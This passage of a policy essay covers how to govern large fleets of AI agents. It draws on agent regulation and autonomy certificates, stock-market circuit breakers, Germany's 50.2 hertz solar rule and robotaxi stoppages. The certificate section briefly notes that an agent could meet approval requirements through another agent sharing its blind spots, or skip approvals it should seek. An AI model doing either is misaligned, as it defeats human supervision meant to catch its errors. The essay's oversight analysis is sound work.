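Enforcement also focuses on single products. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that since August the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could stop a shared fault in many agents at once. But one researcher she interviewed warned that developers can claim to have shut the model down and switched to another. Legal experts also disagree about how these powers apply to models still in testing, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face.

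On 30 October, the four UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual users. It also describes the regulators' current work and how they will cooperate as use of these agents grows. A statement of this kind cannot create a new licence. On 16 November, DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers with the regulators' expectations of firms that launch such agents.

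A week later, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulators know that agents interact, since a DRCF foresight paper in March included interaction with other agents in its definition of agentic AI. Still, a focus on personal agents suits the purchasing fleet poorly, because its users are manufacturers.

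Gardhouse and colleagues describe two US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which place duties on large developers of advanced AI instead of sorting systems by intended use. Three manufacturers and a parts market would fall outside both laws unless they developed advanced AI models themselves.

Guidance from American and allied cybersecurity agencies is more directly about agents. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* lists the guidance's main recommendations as minimal access rights, close monitoring, phased deployment and human approval for high-risk actions. All of these would help a fleet, but an organisation could follow them without knowing what other companies' agents were doing.

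### Certificates for a single agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues have proposed the closest thing to a working design for certifying software agents. It has five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 2 they share it with the agent, and at level 3 they advise. At level 4 they only approve certain actions or help when the agent is stuck, and at level 5 they can only watch or switch the agent off. The certificate gives the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment.

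To obtain an autonomy certificate, a developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will not exceed the claimed level of autonomy. An outside body, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own tests. If the agent's specifications or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate. A fleet certificate could use the same process.

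The certificate covers too little to justify approving a fleet. All 180 purchasing agents on the shared model could hold valid level 4 certificates, because an agent's level does not depend on how many others run the same model or how much they spend in total. Feng and colleagues suggest that certificates would help developers choose agents that work well together, but do not test this.

The definition of a user creates another difficulty because it includes AI agents as well as people. A purchasing agent could therefore qualify for level 4 by seeking approval from an agent with the same model and blind spots. A fleet's certificate should specify that a person gives the approval, or at least disclose when an agent does.

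The suggested test also measures something slightly different from what the certificate is meant to guarantee. The agent first attempts tasks without help, and testers add help until it reaches a pass mark. If the pass mark were 80%, an agent that completed 60% of its tasks alone would fail the first round. It could then pass with a user's approvals and receive level 4, despite having completed most tasks without them. The outside body would still have to check whether the agent had skipped approvals it should have sought.

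Autonomy certificates would still be useful evidence for a fleet assessor. An agent's autonomy level indicates what kind of help it will request. Testers could also measure how often it will do so, which the assessor needs to know to set the supervision limit.

### False confidence and liability

Critics can object that a certificate makes people less careful. A supplier who sees that a fleet is certified may stop checking unusual orders, even though the assessor may have missed a link between agents or tested the fleet in an unrealistic simulation. After an accident, the operator could argue that it did everything required. This concern is realistic, because a developer that follows the Code of Practice gains a legal presumption that it meets the corresponding duties under the AI Act.

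The objection is a good reason to keep certificates narrow. A certificate that just said "certified safe" would encourage false confidence, while one that states a limit of 1 million euros an hour on one market, valid for six months, gives a supplier a clearer idea of what could still go wrong. Having no fleet certificate is also often worse, because suppliers would have to trust the manufacturers' own assurances or certificates for single agents, neither of which would show that 180 agents share a model.

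A certificate should not excuse the operator from liability. The law could treat it as evidence of what the operator promised and let a court decide whether the operator kept that promise and whether the promise was adequate. If a manufacturer secretly ran 120 agents on one model, the certificate would help an injured supplier prove its case. An assessor that carelessly approved the fleet should be liable too, which would give assessors a reason to refuse a paying client.

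This approach fits the position of Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. It would also help with a problem that a legal scholar raised with Soares. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and it is unclear whether regulators should accept that or examine what the manufacturer did to prevent it. A certificate would give regulators a list of precautions to check.

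*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The draft certificate for the purchasing fleet has the same gap, because it assigns duties to the market, the manufacturers and the assessor but none to the model's supplier, whose update could change 100 agents overnight.

A recent amendment to the AI Act offers a partial model for closing this gap. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that if a company adapts an AI system for a high-risk use, the original provider must share technical documents, known failures and access for testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for such uses. A similar exemption for fleets would let a supplier sell the same model to all three manufacturers without having to share any of this with the assessor.

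## Automatic limits and halts: what financial markets do

Something has to hold a certified fleet to its limits while it runs. Stock markets do this automatically. The US rules work in layers, from a single order up to the whole market:

| Layer | Who measures | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | The broker connected to the exchange | Limits on credit, price and size that the broker sets | The broker's software blocks the order |
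| Each share, by day | Two data processors | For most shares, 5% or 10% from the recent average price | Trading venues refuse trades outside the band, and the listing exchange may pause the share |
| Each share, overnight | The listing exchange | 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | Trading venues refuse trades outside the band, and the listing exchange may halt the share |
| The whole market, by day | The exchanges, from the S&P 500 index | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous close | All exchanges stop for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

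### Checks on each order

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires a broker connected to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off.

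In the European Union, the trading venue checks orders too. The draft rules in *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, keep many of the existing controls. A venue rejects any order outside a set price range or above a maximum size, and limits how many orders each member can send per second. It must also have a kill switch that cancels a member's unexecuted orders, and members must have their own.

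The rules on testing are weaker. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires members to declare that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly conditions and to explain how, but it doesn't require the venue to check whether the tests were adequate or what they found. A fleet assessor who relied on such declarations would learn little about how the algorithms behave together.

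### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A kill switch cancels waiting orders but cannot undo completed trades, so delay in using it is expensive. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the loss occurred because a technician had installed a software update on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the update reused the setting that switched that function on. That server then kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them.

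As a result, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

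Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but no software enforced it. At the average rate that morning, the positions exceeded the limit in about a second. Price limits would have been a poor substitute, because Knight's trading did not move the price very far in many of the stocks.

The market access rule already applied, and Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under it. Exchanges later offered their own kill switches. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their software and report failures. The regulation did not cover brokers such as Knight, so the main lesson for brokers was to enforce the existing market access rule.

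### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a fault inside one firm, but much of the damage in the crash of 6 May 2010 came from how trading programs responded to one another.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, describes how a large investor began an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. These contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

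High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then passed them among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume without adding real buyers, and the sale program sold faster when volume rose. For example, it would sell 900 contracts a minute when volume was 10,000, but 2,700 if traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 30,000.

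The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares had no such pause. Many automated traders withdrew, so sell orders executed against placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their values moments before, with prices ranging from a penny or less to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

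US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to that day's fall by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation in 2016. But the feedback between volume and selling did not depend on anyone breaking a rule, and most of the orders involved would probably have passed if each had been checked individually.

In June 2010, exchanges began a trial that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned the placeholder bids. But the pause came only after a trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade could cause it. In April 2011, the exchanges proposed replacing the trial with price bands, which block trades at such prices.

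### Price bands and pauses for each share

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how these bands, known as limit up-limit down, work today. Two data processors average each share's trades over the previous five minutes and set a band around the result. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way if the share is in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. A share averaging $25 with a 5% band can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The bands for S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

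If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. If they don't, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. In 2025, shares reached this state 97,195 times, and 11% of those cases led to a pause. Pausing immediately in every case would have caused about nine times as many pauses.

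The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, concluded that the bands need no recalibration. Its figures measure how often the bands take effect, but not how much harm they prevent.

Because the bands follow the price, they limit how fast it moves rather than how far. Suppose a share falls steadily by 1% a minute. Its price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The processors don't update the reference price continuously, so the share's price can be up to about 3.6% below that. The share can therefore lose 26% in half an hour without reaching a 5% band. Catching a slow fall requires a second limit measured from a fixed price, just as the purchasing fleet needs a daily spending limit as well as an hourly one.

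The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bases the overnight bands on two fixed prices, the official closing price and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. Each band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher. A share that closes at $50 and drops to $45 by 7:45 p.m. can therefore trade between $36 and $60 overnight. The National's *US stock exchanges move to 23-hour trading, five days a week* (2026) reported the longer hours on 6 December, the date the new bands were due to start.

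At night, reaching the band does not automatically pause trading in a share. The listing exchange can halt the share, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band, but it then stays closed until the overnight session ends. This makes sense when few traders are active, because a five-minute pause may not bring any new buyers.

A fixed band can also stop the price from reflecting news. If an announcement at midnight makes the $50 share worth only $30, nobody will want to pay $36, the lowest price allowed before 4 a.m. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reported that participants in a roundtable had a similar concern that proposed restrictions could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. Adding a halt may not help. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025), from the US exchange MEMX, supported overnight bands but questioned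 whether halts were necessary or useful alongside a fixed reference price. The exchanges plan to collect data on overnight trading before they propose permanent rules.

### Halting the whole market

The market-wide breaker is older than the bands. In 2010 it was triggered by falls in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, starting at 10%. The Dow fell about 9% in the May crash, so the breaker did not trigger. A 10% fall would not have triggered it either, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when that threshold no longer applied.

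Since 2013 the breaker has used the broader S&P 500 index. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. A 7% fall stopped trading on four days in March 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How separate halts interacted on 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, pauses and delays in one part of the market made trading harder in others. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the SEC staff's summary of that morning. E-Mini futures fell to their 5% limit before the market opened, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then opened many of its listed stocks late, because its opening process was partly manual on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks.

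Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share, were already trading. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which is risky when many of the shares have no reliable price. In the opening minutes, the volume of displayed orders for these funds and similar products was more than 90% below normal, while sell orders surged.

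The price bands then paused funds that had fallen too fast. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 pauses that day, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, which means many of them came out of one pause and entered another. Each pause also removed a price that dealers could have used to value or hedge similar funds.

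The late openings were only part of the cause. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although all the stocks it held had opened on schedule, and that 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause at all. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a spike in trading and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Whether similar funds paused varied with these two factors. This is good evidence about which funds were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many pauses a different opening procedure would have prevented.

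The late openings also affected the market-wide breaker. The official S&P 500 index used prices from each share's home exchange, so it counted unopened shares at Friday's closing price. If half the index by value had not opened and the other half had fallen 8%, the index would show a fall of only 4%. That morning it showed a fall of at most 5.2%, so it did not reach the breaker's 7% threshold, although the shares' actual trades implied a fall of 8%.

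It is less clear whether a halt would have helped. The largest S&P 500 fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt could have prevented some very bad trades but could also have delayed the recovery.

Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility* lists the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges as one of the issues the SEC staff examined. The exchanges later dealt with part of this problem. NYSE made it easier to open shares electronically on volatile days. Other exchanges can no longer resume trading a paused share before the listing exchange reopens it. The listing exchanges also adopted similar reopening auctions, in which the permitted price range widens in steps if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price. This makes a share less likely to reopen at an unrealistic price and immediately pause again.

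### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

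Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so make the halt more likely. Suppose a trader who needs to sell today would get a price 0.5% better on average by selling gradually if the market stays open, but would expect to lose 4% if it closes first. Selling gradually is worthwhile only while the chance of a closure is below one in nine, where the expected gain and loss are equal (8/9 × 0.5% = 1/9 × 4%). As the index approaches the threshold, more traders judge the chance to be higher than this and sell at once, which pushes the index down further.

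Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed formally that a halt can increase price swings by making people trade earlier. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market of optimists and pessimists in which the optimists borrow to buy shares. Nobody can adjust a position during a halt, so borrowing becomes dangerous as a halt approaches. The optimists sell, and the price falls until the pessimists are willing to buy. In this model, the circuit breaker lowers prices, raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt.

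The Chinese falls fit this theory but could also have happened without a magnet effect. Suppose the index normally moves about 2.5% in a day and was four times as volatile as usual that week. If its movements were random, it would go from 5% down to 7% down within six minutes about one time in five. The same drop within two minutes would happen only about one time in 50, so the fall on 7 January is harder to explain by volatility alone, but sell orders that built up during the halt could account for some of its speed.

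American experience with halts is mixed. On 27 October 1997, when the thresholds were set in points, a 350-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow fell another 200 points and reached the next threshold, which closed the market early. In March 2020, however, none of the four halts was followed by a second on the same day. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell about 12% but never reached the 13% threshold. The exchanges' working group reviewed those days and found no significant evidence of a magnet effect.

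Studies of limits on individual shares also disagree. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7% a day. It found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction.

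Much of the difference may come from how much traders stood to lose if a halt caught them. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and crossing it shut sellers out for the rest of the day. The American thresholds are six points apart, and the second stops trading for only 15 minutes. Spanish traders could expect to trade again within minutes. There have been too few market-wide halts to settle the question, but they are a good reason to keep thresholds well apart and early halts short.

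### The EU's revised standard

The EU lets each trading venue set its own thresholds. After the energy crisis of 2022, it amended its law on financial markets so that venues must also be able to halt trading in emergencies. The amendment also lets national regulators step in if a venue fails to act. ESMA then drafted a more detailed standard, RTS 7a, and sent it to the European Commission on 10 April 2025.

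Under the draft, most venues would have to use trading halts or price collars, which reject orders priced outside a set range. They would normally need to measure price moves from both a fixed and a moving reference price, but a venue could use just one if it convinced its national regulator that one was enough. The fixed reference would catch the slow fall that a moving band misses.

The draft contains no standard percentages. Each venue would need a written method for choosing its thresholds, which takes account of:

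- how easily people can trade the security, its usual price level and how much that price varies;
- the venue's own rules and trading system;
- prices on the venue and, where relevant, in other markets;
- how often the breaker triggered in previous years.

The venue would have to base changes on statistics where it has them, review the method every year and plan for cases in which staff override the settings. This suits markets that differ widely. For example, some respondents to ESMA's consultation said that bonds and similar securities are priced outside the venue, so large moves on the venue in rarely traded securities are often not a sign of disorder. The draft lets venues without a central order book or periodic auctions use other mechanisms if they can justify them.

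Venues would publish how their breakers work, including the shortest possible halt and the limits of any price collar. ESMA had also wanted them to publish how often the breakers triggered, but dropped this after respondents warned that detailed figures could mislead the public or help manipulators. ESMA instead asked for a description in each venue's report to its regulator. Outside researchers lose useful data as a result. The American committee publishes such counts every year, and without them an outsider could not have calculated that only 11% of limit states lead to a pause.

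RTS 7a had not replaced the existing standard by September 2026, when the EU's legal database still listed the European Commission's 2017 regulation as in force. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential level 2 acts* (2025) reported that the Commission had postponed measures under 115 mandates until October 2027, which may include RTS 7a. The Commission has adopted other parts of the package. In February 2026 it adopted rules on a separate subject from the same ESMA report, and A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation setting RTS on order execution policy* (2026) describes another standard it adopted by April.

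The amended law remains in force despite the delay. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review*, ESMA stated in October 2025 that firms should generally follow the revised provisions even though the detailed standards were late. Until RTS 7a applies, venues can also work from the older standard and ESMA's existing guidelines.

### What other fleets can copy

Like an exchange, the parts market can halt every order that passes through it, but the purchasing agents could then go to other websites or directly to suppliers. In Subrahmanyam's analysis, traders similarly move to a second market when the main one might halt. US exchanges avoid this problem by halting together. Three manufacturers could agree that a halt on the parts market also stops their agents from buying the same parts elsewhere, but the market couldn't enforce that agreement alone, and nobody could enforce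 it on the open web.

A breaker also needs a quantity that reflects the harm and is available quickly. A share price is unusually convenient because every trade updates it. The parts market's record of total commitments is a similar measure, but a fleet that leaks customer data has no equivalent. Even a good measure can be out of date, as the S&P 500 index was in August 2015, so the purchasing fleet's envelope limits the age of the market's record.

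Stopping also has to be safer than continuing. When trading in a share is paused, investors still own their shares and can usually sell them minutes later. A purchasing agent can often wait too, although a factory may lose money if a part arrives late. A drone in flight or a robotaxi in traffic can't safely stop where it is, so copying a trading pause could replace one hazard with another.

Software agents may also produce a magnet effect. Suppose the purchasing agents can see that the fleet has used 900,000 euros of its hourly limit of 1 million. An agent that waits for a better price expects to save 100 euros if the budget lasts, but to lose 900 euros if it runs out first. The agent should order immediately once it thinks the chance of the budget running out exceeds 10%. If all 300 agents reason this way, they will use up the budget even though many of them could have waited.

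Keeping some of the budget for urgent orders would reduce this pressure. If running out cost an agent only 100 euros, waiting would be worthwhile until the chance of that reached 50%. Giving each company a fixed share would also stop the companies from racing one another, but would leave some capacity unused. Hiding the running total might help, but agents could still infer it from refused orders. Testers can check whether the limit makes agents order earlier by running the simulated fleet with and without it.

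A halt also needs a plan for restarting. If 300 agents save up their orders during a 15-minute pause and send them all at the end, the market may have to stop again. An exchange collects waiting orders in an auction and restarts trading at a single price. The parts market could do something similar for bearings of the same type, but not for orders that differ in quality, delivery date and payment terms. It could admit those orders gradually instead.

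The checks on each order are the easiest part to copy, because they need neither a market price nor a central venue. An operator on the open web can block any payment that would take its own agents' total spending above a fixed amount. This would limit a failure like Knight's, provided the operator's software enforces the total before each payment. It would not prevent a crash like that of May 2010, which no single firm could have stopped by checking its own orders.

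## Monitoring a fleet and stopping it safely

Besides blocking bad orders, an operator needs to know when the fleet as a whole is heading for trouble. Monitoring the quantities in the envelope, such as the number of active agents, their total commitments and the share of agents running on one model, shows how close the fleet is to each limit. Other measurements can reveal a problem earlier.

### Early signs of trouble

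Agents that begin to act alike are one such sign. Suppose each of the 300 purchasing agents has a 10% chance of placing an order in any minute, so the market receives 30 orders a minute on average. The spread around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two agents:

Variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 300 agents, each ordering with probability p = 0.1 in a given minute, the market receives an average of 30 orders a minute. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation is about 5 orders. A correlation of only 0.01 between agents doubles it to about 10 without changing the average. Comparing two agents would not reveal so small a correlation, but the minute-to-minute variation in the market's order counts can. The agents may have a good reason to act alike, such as a real shortage, so the market operator should look for the cause before restricting anyone.

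Supervisors' queues also give early warning. Besides waiting times, Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, the time supervisors spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. These figures help show whether a queue is shrinking only because supervisors have stopped reading the requests. When supervisors can't keep up, Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents down, pausing low-priority ones or adding supervisors.

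An assumption about the setting can fail hours before any fleet-level variable changes. During San Francisco's power failure on 20 December 2025, some traffic lights were dark by noon, but requests from Waymo's robotaxis did not surge until about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars coped well in between, so the dark lights may not have looked urgent. A limit on the number of dark signals, with a planned response if it was exceeded, might have given the company hours to reduce its fleet.

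### How early a warning must come

A fleet keeps moving towards its limit while the data arrive and people decide what to do, so the warning level has to be lower than the hard limit:

Warning level = hard limit − fastest growth × total delay

Suppose the parts market samples total commitments once a minute, the figures take a minute to reach a supervisor, the supervisor takes four minutes to decide, and the command takes a minute to reach the agents. The delay is then up to seven minutes. At its fastest, the fleet commits 50,000 euros a minute, or 350,000 in that time. With a hard limit of 1 million euros, the warning has to come when commitments reach 650,000. If the market sampled every ten minutes, the delay would be up to 16 minutes and the warning would have to come at 200,000.

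A warning that low would probably go off during ordinary business, and supervisors would learn to ignore it. The market could instead base the warning on the current rate of spending rather than the fastest possible one. At 10,000 euros a minute, seven minutes of spending comes to 70,000 euros, so the warning could be set at 930,000. But a price alert can raise the rate within seconds, so the ledger still has to refuse orders at the limit.

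Quantities that grow exponentially need an even wider gap between the warning level and the limit. If the number of agents repeating a false price doubles every three and a half minutes, it quadruples in seven. A limit of 40 such agents therefore needs a warning at 10 to give seven minutes' notice.

### Graded responses

The operator should decide in advance what to do at each warning level. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes such responses for a single robot. As conditions worsen, the system may reduce the robot's autonomy, restrict its actions or put it into a minimal-risk state, but it may never loosen the robot's limits. A fleet's operator can also change the number of agents and the links between them.

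Refusing new agents causes little disruption because work in progress carries on, but it doesn't stop the agents already running. It can also backfire if agents have time limits. If each purchasing agent runs for eight hours and start times are evenly spaced, a two-hour freeze on replacements shrinks the fleet by a quarter, and the remaining agents take over the work of those that expired.

The market can slow interactions, for example by holding each order for 30 seconds. This gives people time to catch errors but makes deliveries later. Delay makes matters worse when agents resend any order that gets no quick answer, or when waiting does damage, as when a robotaxi blocks a junction while it waits for advice.

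Cutting links between groups of agents limits how far errors spread. Suppose each agent has 15 contacts, five of them at other companies, and has a 5% chance of passing an error to each contact. Cutting the outside links lowers R, the average number of contacts an agent passes an error to, from 0.75 to 0.5, so one error leads to an average of two harmful actions instead of four. But the cut also blocks corrections and cancellations. If it also splits the ledger into two copies that each show 400,000 euros left, the two groups can together spend 800,000 euros. The market therefore has to divide the remaining budget before it cuts the links.

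When the operator suspects a problem with one model, it can pause only the agents that run that model, but their work may overload the rest. If 100 of the 300 agents stop and the other 200 take over their orders, each has 50% more to do. If they can handle only 30% more, they fall behind.

An operator can also withdraw the whole fleet from one kind of work. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The pause removes the riskiest setting but may push more cars onto city streets.

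Stopping every agent ends any harm that comes from their actions, but also halts all their work. China's market halts suggest that agents expecting a stop may rush to act before it. Stopping makes matters much worse when other people depend on the agents to keep working or moving.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

European electricity grids run at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators produce more power than people use, and falls when they produce less. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains that German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made generators on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule makes sense for a single solar system, because switching off helps reduce the surplus.

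Solar power was negligible when the rule began. By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economy ministry (BMWi), the capacity at risk equaled that of 9 to 13 large power plants, while Europe's balancing reserve could replace at most 3 gigawatts. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expected the retrofit to cover about 9 gigawatts.

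If a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day and 9 gigawatts of solar power switched off, the grid would be 7 gigawatts short, more than twice what the reserve could cover. VDE noted that the frequency had never reached this level in normal operation and was unlikely to. The danger was therefore hypothetical, but the shutoff rule existed only for that rare event and would have made it worse.

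An ordinance of July 2012 gave network operators three years to retrofit existing systems. One remedy was to have inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, as conventional power stations do. Another, described in a notice from the local utility Stadtwerke Flensburg, *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), was to have systems switch off at different frequencies instead of all at 50.2 hertz.

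Spreading out the thresholds works because the first groups to switch off may end the surplus before the rest reach their thresholds. If the 9 gigawatts were split into ten equal groups, switching off three would remove 2.7 gigawatts. That would turn the 2-gigawatt surplus into a 0.7-gigawatt shortfall, well within the reserve. The thresholds have to be far enough apart for the frequency to respond before the next group switches off.

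pv magazine (2014) reported delays in retrofitting about 90,000 medium-sized systems, because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to take part. According to Clean Energy Wire, inverters now throttle their output continuously instead of switching off. The rule had stayed the same while the number of systems it covered grew enormously, and correcting it meant changing the settings of hundreds of thousands of them. As a fleet grows, a regulator should therefore recheck any threshold that many agents share, and require a way to change it quickly.

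### The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

During the power failure in San Francisco, the hazard was cars that waited in place. Between noon and 11 p.m. that day, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

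People had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. (SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops, not cars.) The share of stops that resolve themselves is a poor measure of safety, because a few cars did much of the known harm. At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure.

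The immediate cause was the surge in requests for remote staff to confirm that a car could cross a dark junction. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Even if all 70 had been on duty and had dealt only with these cars, each would have had about 12. One assistant may be able to manage 12 cars when requests arrive one at a time, but if all 12 sent requests at once and each check took 30 seconds, the last car would wait six minutes for an answer.

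Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., roughly 55 minutes after the surge began. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That protocol is sensible for one passenger, but it kept more cars on streets that were already jammed. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out mobile networks. A fallback that depends on a message from remote staff could therefore fail for the same reason as the traffic lights.

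Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should shorten its reaction time. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more information and send fewer requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo has trained its hotline staff further and created a system for prioritising problems. These changes address the causes of the backlog, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has per remote operator or when it would expand its capacity to respond. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether another surge would overwhelm its staff.

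### Later robotaxi stoppages

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). Monitoring the cars' surroundings would not have helped, because the streets were working normally. The cars needed a way to get out of traffic that did not depend on the failed system. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets but left existing cars in service.

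Waiting can also become unsafe over time. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

The most recent response was more gradual. Waymo paused its service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused jams. Reducing the fleet early leaves fewer cars that can get stranded, but the reduction has to finish before the streets become impassable.

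### A fallback state for the whole fleet

A fallback state that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for hundreds. One car stopped at the kerb is a minor nuisance, but there may not be enough kerb space for 800. The fleet's fallback plan therefore needs to specify where the agents go, in what order, how many each place can hold and how long they can stay there.

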